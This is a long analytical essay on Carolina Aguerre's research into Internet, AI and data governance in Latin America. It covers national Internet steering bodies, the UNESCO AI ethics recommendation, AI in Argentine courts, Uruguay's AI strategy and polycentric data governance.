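# Carolina Aguerre on AI and Internet Governance in Latin America

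## Internet governance in Latin America and Aguerre's work to 2020

Carolina Aguerre is a Uruguay-based social scientist who studies the governance of the Internet, data and artificial intelligence, chiefly in Latin America. Her main post is associate professor in the Department of Humanities and Communication at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay. She also belongs to the Centro de Estudios en Tecnología y Sociedad (CETyS), a research centre of the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. The Uruguayan university lists her as an affiliated researcher at CETyS since 2016. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum that has discussed Internet policy since 2006 but makes no binding decisions, lists her as honorary co-director of CETyS on its *Aguerre, Carolina* page. The International Institute of Communications' *Carolina Inés Aguerre Regusci* page gives both titles, so she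 evidently holds both.

CETyS researches and offers training in Internet policy, data protection, cybersecurity and related subjects. It works from the perspective of Latin America and the wider Global South, a contested label for countries with less economic and political weight in setting global rules. *CETyS*, a page about the centre from the electronic-government conference ICEGOV, gives its founding year as 2007, but a 2018 report that the centre helped produce gives 2006.

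Aguerre earned a master's degree at Goldsmiths College in London and, in 2015, a doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires, with a thesis on Internet governance in Argentina and Brazil. She says she is interested in technologies that emerge mostly in the North and take particular local forms elsewhere, under a globalisation she calls "neither homogeneous nor just". Until 2020, when she began working on AI policy through a UNESCO expert group and the Global Partnership on AI, she pursued this interest mostly by studying who in a Latin American country gets a say over the Internet, and through what kind of body.

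### Who decides about .br

Internet governance means making and applying the rules, standards and shared decisions by which people run and use the Internet. The Brazilian government's *Internet Governance* page bases its description of the term on the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 United Nations summit text that calls for the "full involvement" of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. This approach is usually called multistakeholder governance, meaning that governments, companies, civil society, technical bodies and academics all take part in decisions.

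Managing country-code domains, the address endings that belong to a country or territory, such as .uy or .ar, is one example of Internet governance. In Brazil, a non-profit body called NIC.br keeps the register of names under .br and hands out blocks of Internet addresses. NIC.br does not set its own policy, and since December 2005 it has carried out the decisions of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI) (Aguerre, Canabarro and colleagues, 2018, *Mapeo de las Iniciativas de Gobernanza de Internet Nacionales en América Latina*).

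The committee dates from 1995. In its early years the government chose or endorsed the members from other sectors. Since a presidential order of 2003, each sector has elected its own representatives, and the government has held the largest block of seats but not a majority, according to *Internet Policy Formation in Latin America* (Aguerre and Galperin, 2015). A hosting company or consumer group that dislikes a rule for .br can therefore take its objection to elected members, and the ministries cannot carry a vote alone. Above the national level, ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages the worldwide list of address endings. Until 2016 it did this under contract to the US Department of Commerce, and Brazil objected to that contract for years.

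Other countries run the same technology under different institutions. Argentina's .ar was a minor concern of the foreign ministry's IT department for two decades. Costa Rica's .cr belongs to the National Academy of Sciences, and Mexico's .mx developed inside a university.

### From the registries to the IGF

Aguerre had first-hand experience of these organisations before she wrote most of her research on them. According to the IGF's *Carolina Aguerre*, her speaker page for the 2016 forum, she has worked on Internet governance since the 2004 preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). That United Nations summit produced the Tunis Agenda and led to the creation of the IGF. From 2011 to 2016 she was general manager of LACTLD, the association of country-code registries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

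From 2012 to 2014 she also sat on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the programme of the IGF's annual meeting. Dixit, a magazine of the Universidad Católica del Uruguay, interviewed her about the appointment and described her as one of eight people worldwide chosen for the academic and technical community. The International Institute of Communications says she served two periods on the MAG but gives no dates, and the IGF's pages list only 2012 to 2014.

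The main political dispute of those years was over how much of this work governments should take back. Aguerre (2013), in *Enhancing Stakeholder Cooperation*, a guest post for the North American address registry ARIN, described "enhanced cooperation", a principle inherited from WSIS, as hotly contested. The dispute had peaked in Dubai in 2012, when states met to revise a telecommunications treaty under the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which each state has one vote. Many commentators saw signing the treaty as support for state control of the Internet. *Beyond Dubai* (2013), an LSE Network Economy Forum post that appears to be Aguerre's, disputed this for Latin America, arguing that most signatories there had signed "in spite of the Internet and not because of" it.

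Costa Rica, Chile, Colombia and Peru refused to sign the treaty, and Aguerre and Galperin later offered an explanation for why other Latin American countries signed it. They argued that the region's diplomats knew and trusted the UN's rules, and that the signatories, many of which had also consistently supported multistakeholder governance, saw the treaty as a way to give developing countries more of a voice. This explanation is plausible and helps correct the view that countries fell into only two camps, but Aguerre and Galperin offer no testimony from any delegation that signed.

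### Three national bodies, with Brazil as the yardstick

That 2015 working paper is the fullest statement of Aguerre's early research. She wrote it with Hernan Galperin, then a colleague at San Andrés. They released the draft in April as number 17 in CETyS's series, and the Internet Policy Observatory, a research programme at the University of Pennsylvania, published the same study in June.

The authors chose Argentina, Costa Rica and Mexico, and worked backwards from each country's arrangements to their causes, using laws, official documents, earlier histories and interviews from 2014. They sorted their findings into three dimensions: technical (the day-to-day running of addresses and protocols), institutional (national bodies where the parties debate and coordinate) and systemic (attempts to change the international rules). They argue that countries in the region had mostly stayed at the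 technical level, and that a country needs working national institutions before it can have much influence abroad. They give Brazil as an example of a country that managed this.

| Body | Origin | Formality | Who takes part | Working method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina: Commission for Internet Policy | April 2014, by order of the communications secretariat | Official resolution | Eight government agencies | Coordinates official positions |
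| Costa Rica: Internet Consulting Council | October 2012, at the call of the .cr registry | Advisory, with no clear membership rules | Institutions from several sectors, most of them state bodies | Six working groups; meets every six months |
| Mexico: Initiative Group | Early 2013, from talks that the .mx registry convened | No legal status, by choice | Twelve individuals from five sectors | Mailing list, consensus, public "Dialogues" |
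| Brazil: Internet Steering Committee | 1995, with a reform in 2003 | Formal and state-sanctioned | Elected sector representatives; government lacks a majority | Takes decisions that NIC.br carries out |

Argentina's communications secretariat set up the commission the day before the opening of NETmundial, a global meeting on Internet governance that followed the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance. It did so because Brazil, the host, had asked Argentina to name three government delegates, and several offices had a claim to go. The secretariat promised to bring in outside groups. It met them once, in May 2014. Officials then said they first needed safeguards to ensure that such groups were "legitimate representatives of their communities". Later that year Congress passed a sweeping telecommunications law within two months of its introduction, and the commission contributed nothing to the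 debate.

Members of Costa Rica's council disagreed about its role. The telecommunications regulator treated it as a place to hear other views and felt no obligation to discuss the country's position on the Dubai treaty there. The registry and the business members thought they were taking part in governance. The council still had practical results, including support for the country's first Internet exchange point, which opened in June 2014 and lets local networks pass traffic to one another directly. Mexico's group held a two-day public meeting in November 2013 that more than 3,000 devices joined remotely, and it agreed on a Mexican position for NETmundial.

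Aguerre and Galperin conclude from these cases that governments were formalising informal coordination among engineers, academics and officials who had known each other for years. The old arrangements were inadequate for dealing with privacy, surveillance and net neutrality (the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike). The conclusion fits Argentina well but Costa Rica only in part, since a scientific academy, not a ministry, convened the council there. Mexico is also hard to fit, because a new digital-strategy office under the president prompted the group's formation but its members wanted to stay informal, as the authors acknowledge.

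They also found, in a result that has perhaps held up better, that countries outside Brazil organised regionally before they organised at home, the reverse of what one would expect. The regional IGF began in 2008, several years before these countries' national bodies. The authors tentatively suggest that this happened because the global institutions became established quickly and promoted regional offshoots of themselves. They also reject the label "swing states", which analysts of the Dubai vote had applied to countries without a clear preference, arguing that Latin America has long traditions of both intergovernmental and multistakeholder work.

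The authors warn against generalising to the region from so few countries, and all three bodies were less than three years old. The interviewees they cite are also largely insiders, such as the director of the .cr registry, a policy adviser at the .mx registry and an official in the Mexican president's office. An interviewee supplied the claim that no multistakeholder initiative before Mexico's meeting had led to such a concrete result. At the time, Aguerre was running the registries' regional association, which Mexico's registry had helped to found. Her position probably accounts for much of the paper's detail, but it also means that readers learn a good deal about how the conveners saw these bodies and very little about how anyone left out saw them.

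### Mapping the region, 2017 to 2020

The next project was broader but less detailed. It followed a first survey of national forums, GISWatch's *The national IGF landscape in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2017). Aguerre and colleagues covered initiatives in fourteen countries between September 2017 and May 2018. They used documents, archives, participant observation, an online survey, and interviews with each initiative's coordinators.

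Brazil held the first national forum in 2011, but such forums became regular in the region only after 2013. Aguerre and colleagues distinguish two waves of institution-building and trace how global Internet organisations and well-connected local ones influenced the forums' creation and survival. A national forum that depends on the established Internet organisations may also take its agenda from them, which would affect who gets a say. The study itself had ties to such organisations, with NIC.br as a partner and two of the five researchers working as advisers to Brazil's steering committee.

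Aguerre's sole-authored article *The who, the what and the how* appeared in the journal *PoliTICs* in April 2020. It maps Internet governance in the region by stakeholders (who), issues (what) and mechanisms (how). Luca Belli, who co-wrote another piece in the same issue, described the collection as an effort to identify good and bad practices in multistakeholder bodies that others could copy or avoid. Researchers at the United Nations University (UNU) group the article with the 2015 working paper as accounts of how Internet governance in the region evolved, and criticise the literature as a whole for neglecting regional integration organisations.

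### Open to whom?

Even when a forum is open to everyone, those who can afford to attend can dominate it. Following Internet policy takes specialist staff, travel, weeks of meetings and, at the global level, good English, which a telecommunications company can pay for but a rural cooperative usually cannot. Oppermann (2018) observes in *Internet Governance in the Global South* that money and infrastructure help determine what reaches the agenda, locally as well as globally. The collection, which includes a chapter by Aguerre on the region's country-code registries, was published in three languages, but Oppermann thought that was too few. When Aguerre and colleagues did their mapping, about half the people of Latin America and the Caribbean had no Internet connection.

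Critics in the region draw different lessons from this. CADE, an alliance of civil-society groups, holds that including more organisations is not enough unless their participation has some effect. Cortés (2014), in *La gobernanza de Internet*, goes further and argues that the debate has focused too much on governance itself and too little on its implications. Defenders can answer that the alternative is worse. Paula Oteguy of LACNIC, the regional address registry, contrasts national and regional forums with centralised or purely state-led processes. The Argentine commission is a fair illustration of her point, since it was made up only of officials, gave outsiders one hearing and then fell silent on the main law of the year.

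Aguerre has conceded much of the objection. In 2015 she and Galperin warned that national bodies would have to deal with "self-interest and capture". They presented Brazil's sector elections as one way to do this, but doubted that it would work everywhere. Such elections stop a government from picking its own critics, but do less for people who belong to no organised sector. By 2018 Aguerre and colleagues were asking whether national elites had formed around Internet governance, and whether these made the forums more open or more closed, but they left the question to later research.

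Aguerre (2021), in a set of slides titled *La relevancia de la educación en Gobernanza de Internet en la región*, lists several gaps in the region: too few participants who understand the politics and practice of the field, a lack of accredited courses, a weak ability to raise the region's own problems, and difficulty connecting the older agenda of addresses and protocols with the wider effects of digital technology. Her most direct response to these gaps is the Diploma in Internet Governance, which she founded and has directed since 2017. It teaches scholars and practitioners from Latin America and the Caribbean the technical and institutional basics, the legal and economic effects of the Internet's growth, and newer technologies such as AI. It aims to make them more effective in national and international meetings.

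CETyS launched the course with CABASE, the Argentine association of Internet providers. The first two editions took place on the San Andrés campus and the third in Bento Gonçalves, in southern Brazil. For the fourth, in 2020 and 2021, Aguerre planned online teaching followed by a residential session in Mexico. The graduate school of the Universidad Católica del Uruguay now hosts the course.

Aguerre's list of gaps omits money and English. The diploma treats exclusion mainly as a shortage of knowledge and contacts, the part of the problem a university can address. Graduates still need an employer who will pay for their travel and time. Without figures on where graduates come from and which of them go on to take part, it is hard to tell whether the course broadens the range of people who attend these forums or trains successors to the current participants.

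## AI ethics and national AI policy, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Aguerre began to ask who sets the rules for artificial intelligence and what smaller countries can do about them, as she had long asked about the Internet. Her first large project on the subject was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

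### Drafting the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states commissioned the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2019. In March 2020 UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 people to an Ad Hoc Expert Group to draft it, and the International Institute of Communications lists Aguerre as a member. The group revised its draft after public and regional consultations and delivered it that September. Government representatives negotiated the wording in 2021, and the member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November that year, according to the OECD. Because governments reworked the experts' draft, Aguerre's membership of the group does not show that she wrote any particular clause.

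The Recommendation covers values, principles and areas of policy. Two of its provisions deal with unequal capacity. Under the principle of fairness, the most technologically advanced countries have a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced. In paragraph 49, UNESCO accepts that states will be "at different stages of readiness" to apply the text, and undertakes to develop a method for "interested" states to assess their readiness. Neither provision obliges rich countries to pay for anything. Poor countries can count on an assessment and may get some help afterwards.

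From 2020 to 2022 Aguerre also took part in the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020 to bring officials and outside experts together on applied projects. Mexico was the only Latin American founding member.

### AI in Argentina's courts

While governments negotiated the Recommendation, CETyS was studying how much courts in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay already used AI. Courts are an obvious place to try AI because they produce enormous amounts of text, but doing so is risky because their decisions affect people's basic rights. Aguerre worked on the regional project and described the Argentine case with Gonzalo Bustos Frati in a chapter of Ramos's *Argentina en Internet* (2022), a collection marking 35 years of the .ar domain. Bustos Frati and Bruno Gorgone had done the Argentine fieldwork for an earlier study, using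 documents and in-depth interviews.

The project examined each country at three levels: national policy and the international setting (macro), the judiciary as an organisation (meso), and the individuals who push a new practice inside an old institution (micro). For Argentina, the researchers counted only initiatives in which a judicial body had used at least one AI component. They found four, all in the city of Buenos Aires. Two of the city's 31 criminal and misdemeanour courts, and the judiciary's statistics office, had worked on tools that remove identifying details from court documents. The fourth was Prometea, a programme of the public prosecutor's office that since 2017 has added machine learning to older software built on specialists' rules.

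Argentina had no national policy on AI in the courts, and its judiciary gave officials little training in AI or incentive to use it. The people involved attributed the concentration in Buenos Aires to the city's larger budget. Courts that started their own projects also needed partners. Court 10 worked with Cambá, a technology cooperative, and Court 13 worked with the statistics office. Most interviewees wanted to automate routine tasks so that staff could spend more time with victims or on cases where several rights conflict, but they opposed replacing judges.

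Of the five countries, only Argentina and Colombia had working initiatives. Colombia's were in national bodies, including the Constitutional Court. None of the five had AI-specific legislation or a national strategy for AI in the courts, and in all five the judiciary was digitising more slowly than the executive. Aguerre and Bustos Frati attributed this to opaque judicial practice, weaker public scrutiny and judges' resistance to change.

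They also conclude that alliances between different kinds of organisation are a key factor in bringing AI into the courts, and compare these alliances with the multistakeholder governance of the Internet. The Argentine evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Prometea, the most developed of the four initiatives, had support from the top of the prosecutor's office and started without any alliance; its agreement with the high court of Mendoza province came later. It seems more likely that a single court needs alliances when it has no powerful sponsor. The researchers also studied only initiatives that had produced a working tool, so they could not compare them with failed attempts. The chapter gives no error rates, which matter a good deal for software meant to hide people's names.

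### The state as regulator and user

Aguerre took up the wider problem in "Instituciones estatales contemporáneas e inteligencia artificial" ("Contemporary state institutions and artificial intelligence"), an essay in Lazzarini, Quilici and colleagues' *Inteligencia artificial y política* (2022), a book from the training institute of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. She starts from the premise that the state both regulates AI and is one of its biggest promoters. In Latin America it is usually also the largest holder of data, because the region has no companies on the scale of those in Silicon Valley or China. A welfare ministry that buys software to sort claims, for example, may supply the data, rely on the results and answer for the mistakes.

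Aguerre traces the question of who is responsible for machines' mistakes to debates in the 1960s about delegating authority to them. She observes that legislation increasingly holds a person or company responsible, never the machine. This is difficult in practice because designers, developers, users and equipment suppliers each control only part of a system, and there is no single "kill switch". She argues that one legal entity must be responsible for the whole system, whatever it subcontracts. The remark about the kill switch is a point about liability, but it is the closest the essay comes to the risks of advanced AI. Aguerre discusses accidents, discrimination, manipulation, surveillance and damage to the climate, but not systems that might escape human control.

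Aguerre then asks why discussions of AI governance had come to centre on ethics. By 2019, governments, companies and other organisations had produced nearly seventy sets of principles in response to unreliable evidence (including what she calls junk data), unfair outcomes, and decisions that nobody can trace. She values the UNESCO text because it goes beyond declarations to address areas of public policy. But she reports a growing view that ethics is not enough on its own when software helps decide who gets a job or health insurance, and that it must be combined with human rights, data governance and some attention to power between countries. She considers a data-protection law only the minimum.

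Her main example of regulation is the European Union's AI law, then still a proposal, which sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban some, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and impose checks on high-risk ones. Aguerre notes that police forces in several Latin American countries want to introduce cameras that identify people in public, although these countries have no rules for using them. She also sees a difficulty in the European approach: regulators cannot judge a system from its technology alone, because the same system can be dangerous for one group or purpose and harmless for another.

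Aguerre argues that Latin America may share Europe's position on human rights but lacks Europe's capacity to regulate. She wants governments to build that capacity, cooperate internationally and work out what their own countries need.

This is a sensible position, but Aguerre does not explain the hardest part, which is how a small state would find or pay the inspectors that a risk-based law depends on. They must be able to tell whether a company's assessment of its own product is any good. She also writes that a state which "ratifies" the UNESCO document commits itself to developing policy. But states do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation as they would a treaty, so the commitment depends on a government's willingness to keep it.

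### Uruguay's readiness assessment

Uruguay's government dates the country's adherence to the Recommendation to 2023. That year it also began to apply the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), the diagnostic tool promised in paragraph 49.

RAM, set out in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire covering law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. One question is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. Others concern research spending, computing capacity and the contents of the national AI strategy, if there is one. Some answers are figures from existing databases and others are written descriptions. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, supported by a national team that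 includes officials, academics, companies and civil society.

The result is a country report and a roadmap. UNESCO insists that the aim is not to rank countries, which makes it easier for a government to admit weaknesses but also reduces the pressure to fix them. Countries are still compared, however. For example, Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* presents that country as "a regional leader in AI readiness indicators". According to the Latin American AI index (ILIA), about 50 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, were working with RAM shortly before Uruguay's report came out. Chile had been the first in the world to finish.

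Aguerre helped to draft the international standard and was then UNESCO's consultant for the assessment of Uruguay, where she teaches, against it. Few people can have known the text better, but an outsider might have been quicker to ask whether its questions suited Uruguay.

The assessment fed into a review of Uruguay's 2020 AI strategy, which covered only digital government. Agesic, the country's agency for electronic government, led the review. On 30 June 2023 the agency brought together eleven specialists, five of them from Agesic. The minutes, *Mesa de diálogo “Inteligencia Artificial”* (Government of Uruguay, 2023), list Aguerre as the consultant supporting RAM but record no remarks by her.

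Other participants discussed what the country lacked. Javier Barreiro, a former technology director at Agesic, called governance the unfinished part of the 2020 strategy and thought Uruguay had little ability to put subjects on the international agenda. Aiala Rosá, who leads a language-processing group at the public Universidad de la República, described shortages of equipment and staff, and said that about 100 of the roughly 900 students who enter the engineering faculty graduate. Agustina Pérez Comenale, a lawyer for software companies, warned that firms would find it hard to open up their algorithms while the country's intellectual-property rules were so weak.

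### What entered the national strategy

In November 2023 Uruguay's parliament gave the review a legal basis through Article 74 of Law 20.212, which instructed Agesic to design a strategy for the public and private sectors. The government's resulting *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024–2030* lists RAM as one of the tools of its diagnostic stage.

It is hard to say how much the assessment changed the strategy, because the government does not link individual actions to RAM and the final country report appeared only in October 2024, after the public consultation on the draft had opened. Some of the strategy's plans, including a study of gaps in intellectual-property law, do match concerns from the June meeting. Others go further. The government undertakes to decide, by national consensus, which uses of AI are unacceptable and whether to ban or suspend them. It also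 plans a policy for public purchases of AI, rules for sectors such as health and finance, and supervised trials of new products.

RAM's own questions about national strategies are a fair test of the document:

| RAM question | Uruguay's 2024–2030 strategy |
|---|---|
| Does it have an ethical component? | Yes, ten guiding principles |
| Did different stakeholders contribute? | Yes, more than 300 people in seven dialogue sessions, followed by a public consultation |
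| Does it refer to human rights? | Yes, in both the principles and the plans for regulation |
| Does it provide for monitoring? | Yes, with progress reports every six months and a mid-term review |
| Does it include a detailed implementation plan? | No, a later roadmap will set deadlines, targets and responsibilities |
| Does a dedicated body lead implementation? | Undecided, since designing the institutions is itself one of the actions |
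| Does it allocate a budget? | No sums accompany the actions |
| Does it require impact assessments before deployment? | No, but it plans frameworks for assessing risks |

Uruguay's AI strategy handles values and participation well but funding and responsibility poorly. The government acknowledges that investment is a serious challenge for an economy of the country's size.

Participation was broad but uneven. The dialogue sessions included more than 40 state institutions, 45 private organisations and 11 civil-society organisations, and the government also held discussion groups with children and teenagers. The later public consultation was much smaller and received 28 proposals from 17 organisations and individuals. Officials divided these into 78 points and accepted 63 per cent of them in whole or in part. That is a respectable share, although the count does not distinguish changes in wording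 from changes in policy.

### Whether soft rules change anything

A government can endorse principles, complete a questionnaire and publish a strategy without changing what happens to anyone. Under the Uruguayan strategy's principle of transparency, someone who loses a benefit because of an automated decision should receive enough information to contest it. But the government states that the strategy's principles create no legal obligations beyond those already in force, so a complaint would have to rest on existing legislation, such as the 2008 data-protection law. The OECD (2025) therefore overstates the strategy's legal effect when it says that the strategy "sets rules for how AI should be developed and used".

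Defenders of this route can reply that existing law is often vague about AI, and that principles help officials apply it. The Government of Uruguay makes roughly this case when it describes its principles as the minimum measures and practices for carrying out existing duties. The argument has some merit. In 2022 parliament gave the data-protection authority the power to set criteria for the automated processing of personal data, and guidance on what a fair explanation looks like could help the authority use that power. But the power came from an ordinary statute, passed before UNESCO's assessment began.

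International indices are weaker evidence than they appear. According to ILIA's *Ficha Uruguay* (2024), Uruguay's governance score rose from 35.19 to 69.43 in a year, moving the country from eighth to third in the region on that measure. Its score for international engagement rose from 0 to 50. The index came out before the strategy was final, so these gains cannot reflect the strategy's effects. The higher scores most likely reflect official activity, such as joining agreements and preparing policies. Over the same period, the score for data did not change, and the score for research fell from 74.82 to 54.39.

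The practical results so far are modest. In June 2024 Agesic sent parliament recommendations on how to regulate AI. It also opened an observatory of AI in the public sector, which began with a survey of where the state uses AI and a guide to algorithmic transparency. The observatory also monitors progress on the national strategy, according to the OECD's *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025). A public list of systems helps journalists, auditors and citizens find out which systems exist and challenge them, though it does not protect anyone by itself.

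Governments elsewhere in the region have used both non-binding agreements and binding laws. In August 2024, ministers from seventeen countries signed a declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, with commitments on AI education and on governance that respects human rights. A summit in Montevideo that year approved a regional roadmap for 2024 and 2025 and put Uruguay in charge of the working group that would carry it out. Such meetings may help with the weakness Barreiro described, since small countries are harder to ignore when they act together. Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and issued detailed regulations in 2025.

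Uruguay's next step, a national business council on AI ethics set up with UNESCO's backing, was also voluntary. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council* describes it as the first of its kind in the region. Its plans for 2026 were to bring ethical practices into companies' operations and strengthen technical skills. The council could reach private firms that the 2020 strategy left out. However, the Uruguayan Chamber of Information Technologies, the industry's association, leads it, and Digital Watch mentions no power to inspect or penalise companies. The council may well improve the conduct of firms that want to behave well, but the others will need a regulator of the kind Aguerre thought the region still lacked in 2022.

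## Data governance with many centres of authority, 2020 to 2024

Even when a country builds a capable regulator, much of its citizens' data leaves its territory, and other authorities set rules for the data there. Between 2020 and 2024 Aguerre studied this problem through the idea of polycentric governance, or governance by many partly independent centres of authority that overlap and adjust to one another. The main result was Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte's *Global digital data governance* (2024), an open-access collection of fourteen chapters.

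### From irrigation to data

The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who in 1951 contrasted free societies with command economies run from a single centre. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom of Indiana University turned the idea into a theory of government. Their field studies in the 1970s and 1980s found advantages in having several competing providers, which challenged the conventional opinion that cities would get better and cheaper policing and schooling by merging small departments into large ones.

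Elinor Ostrom, later a Nobel laureate, went on to study shared resources such as water and forests. The standard theory predicted that users would ruin these resources unless the state imposed rules. Fieldwork in California, Nepal and Latin America showed that many users cooperated anyway.

Data fit this theory awkwardly because any number of people can copy a file without using it up, whereas water that one farmer takes is gone for the next. In their chapter of the book, Anjanette Raymond and Scott Shackelford argue that Elinor Ostrom's design principles for shared resources, such as clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties, suit a local data cooperative that can exclude outsiders. For data that circulate worldwide, they look for lessons in the governance of the high seas and outer space.

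### One photograph, many rule-makers

Suppose someone in Vienna posts a photograph on Facebook, and the company copies it from its European headquarters in Ireland to the United States. If the user complains, the Austrian data-protection authority passes the case to its Irish counterpart, which takes the lead. Authorities in other affected countries can object to the Irish draft decision. If the authorities cannot settle the dispute, the European Data Protection Board decides it.

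The Court of Justice of the European Union can also remove the legal basis for such transfers. It did so in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, who objected to American mass surveillance. American law also applies to the photograph once it is in the United States. Trade negotiators claim that data transfers fall within their remit too, although it is uncertain whether World Trade Organization rules written before the Internet era cover them.

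This arrangement is highly polycentric because many bodies can make decisions. It is hardly multistakeholder, because that depends on who takes part in each body, and nearly all the bodies that can rule on the photograph are public authorities or courts, in which companies and civil society have no vote. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee is the opposite case, a single body for .br in which several sectors have seats. Aguerre and colleagues draw the same distinction in their conclusion, calling polycentric and multistakeholder governance "macro and micro versions" of similar arrangements. They suggest that each may encourage the other, but leave the question to later research.

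In her own chapter, Aguerre uses data transfers between Europe and the United States to illustrate overlapping mandates. The American government has treated data flows as a trade matter, while the European Union has tried to keep privacy out of trade agreements. She also argues that such flows have no final arbiter. This is too strong for the European side, where the EU's Court of Justice has twice made the final decision on whether data could leave under a given agreement. The claim is more accurate for transfers as a whole, because the Court cannot change American surveillance law.

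### How the book came about, and what its editors claim

Aguerre dated the project to 2020 in a University of Groningen interview, *A polycentric approach makes it more challenging for regimes to control* (2024). She and Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, a Groningen political economist with whom she has continued to work, were fellows of the Centre for Global Cooperation Research at the University of Duisburg-Essen. They were discussing how data were changing governance well beyond the Internet, and Jan Aart Scholte, the centre's co-director, suggested polycentric theory. The contributors met in two online workshops in 2021.

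In their introduction, the editors define governance as the rules and regulatory processes that bring order, predictability and guided change to some area of life. This definition covers company agreements and technical standards as well as statutes. The editors argue that research on data governance is scattered across disciplines and seldom looks beyond one country, and that a polycentric view can connect this work.

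The editors also think the Ostroms paid too much attention to the choices of individuals and organisations, and too little to the social forces behind those choices. They call their own version "ordered chaos", in which many bodies make rules, but shared norms, habitual practices and deep structures such as capitalism or patriarchy push those rules in similar directions. They therefore expect most data rules to help businesses accumulate profit, whichever body writes them.

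That prediction gives the theory some content, but "ordered chaos" is still hard to test. Almost any finding fits, because disagreement among regulators counts as chaos and agreement counts as order. The editors acknowledge that other terms, such as "regime complex" or "assemblage", could describe much the same thing. They prefer their own partly because it is "compact and easily remembered".

The editors write that using the concept does not mean they approve of what it describes. Aguerre was more positive in the Groningen interview. "We favor a polycentric approach," she said, because many centres of authority make it harder for governments such as China's and Russia's to control the global Internet. She allowed that more central control might in theory become necessary if cyberattacks and disinformation got out of control, but thought it impossible to organise everything under a single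 centre. She and her co-editors are more cautious in their conclusion, where they point out that the many centres include authoritarian ones, and that liberal governments also bypass democratic procedures when they make rules for data.

The other contributors use the concept in different ways. Isabel Rocha de Siqueira and Laís Ramalho examine how data collection for the United Nations' development goals neglects marginalised communities, and propose less extractive methods. Daivi Rodima-Taylor finds that the spread of data in Africa strengthens large technology companies but also gives activists new grounds for collective action. Stefaan Verhulst wants a wider range of people to choose the questions that data scientists try to answer. Susan Aaronson argues that trade agreements can deal with foreign but not domestic disinformation. Clara Iglesias Keller and Bruna Martins dos Santos show,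 partly from Brazilian and Indian proposals to make messages traceable, that regulators treat data as both a cause of disinformation and a means of fighting it.

The editors welcome this variety and reject any single model for all countries. The book is therefore more useful for understanding the range of problems than for deciding what a government should do about them.

### Xue on artificial intelligence

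Janet Hui Xue, who wrote the chapter on AI governance, regards polycentricity as both a problem and a solution. Companies, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations each publish their own principles for AI but do not share a definition of it. Developers gather personal data from many countries and process it in others, so a regulator that checks compliance only within its own borders misses much of what they do. Automation can repeat one development mistake millions of times, with no good way to trace it to its source. Xue also notes that 142 UN member states are not represented in many of the international initiatives.

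Xue's proposed solution draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who identified four forces that regulate behaviour online: law, software code, markets and social norms. For example, legislators might require a company to explain automated decisions, and engineers would then build that requirement into the product. Xue hopes that combining all four forces would keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments, but warns that law and code are hard to translate into each other.

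Her example of what can go wrong is the Dutch tax administration, which used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some childcare benefit claims as high risk. In December 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €2.75 million. The case illustrates the danger well, but it is weak support for having many centres of authority, because the remedy came from one regulator with clear jurisdiction over one identifiable agency. Xue accepts part of this point. She credits the UNESCO Recommendation with partly unifying a repetitive debate, and thinks AI needs more visible and authoritative institutions, both national and global.

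### Whether power spreads along with authority

Campbell-Verduyn gives the book's most direct answer in a chapter on blockchains, which are shared ledgers of transactions that many computers keep and check without relying on a bank. The chapter argues that the technology has reproduced the problems its promoters promise to solve, namely concentrated power and the leaks and failures of central databases. Large pools of computers came to dominate the production of new Bitcoin, and by one estimate 0.01 per cent of holders control more than a quarter of the currency. More than half of the rival Ethereum network came to run on corporate servers, including Amazon's. Most people buy through exchanges, which hold customers' data and money centrally. One exchange, Tokyo-based Mt. Gox, filed for bankruptcy in 2014 after losing customers' Bitcoin worth almost $500 million.

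His main political example is weaker evidence of concentration than the figures on ownership and servers. In 2017 more than 50 companies signed an agreement to change Bitcoin so that it could process more transactions, against the wishes of users who wanted to keep the original design. Campbell-Verduyn treats the resulting split, which created a second currency called Bitcoin Cash, as a victory for the companies. But that November the signatories dropped their plan to increase the main network's capacity because it lacked support, and Bitcoin Cash remained much smaller than Bitcoin.

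The Internet shows a similar pattern. It consists of more than 70,000 networks, most of them private, and each can choose which others to connect to. But Nathalia Sautchuk Patrício finds that it is becoming a more closed system, in which a few companies carry traffic over their own cloud networks and public exchange points matter less.

Aguerre's chapter has evidence on both sides. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian government could not fully stop data from crossing its borders, because citizens and foreign firms found ways around its orders. On the other hand, Google decided what the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that sets Internet protocol standards, would be standardising when it brought the group QUIC, a protocol that reduces delays in Internet traffic. Google had begun developing QUIC around 2012, and people all over the world were already using it through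 the Chrome browser. The task force's engineers had formal authority over the standard, and they improved the protocol and adopted it.

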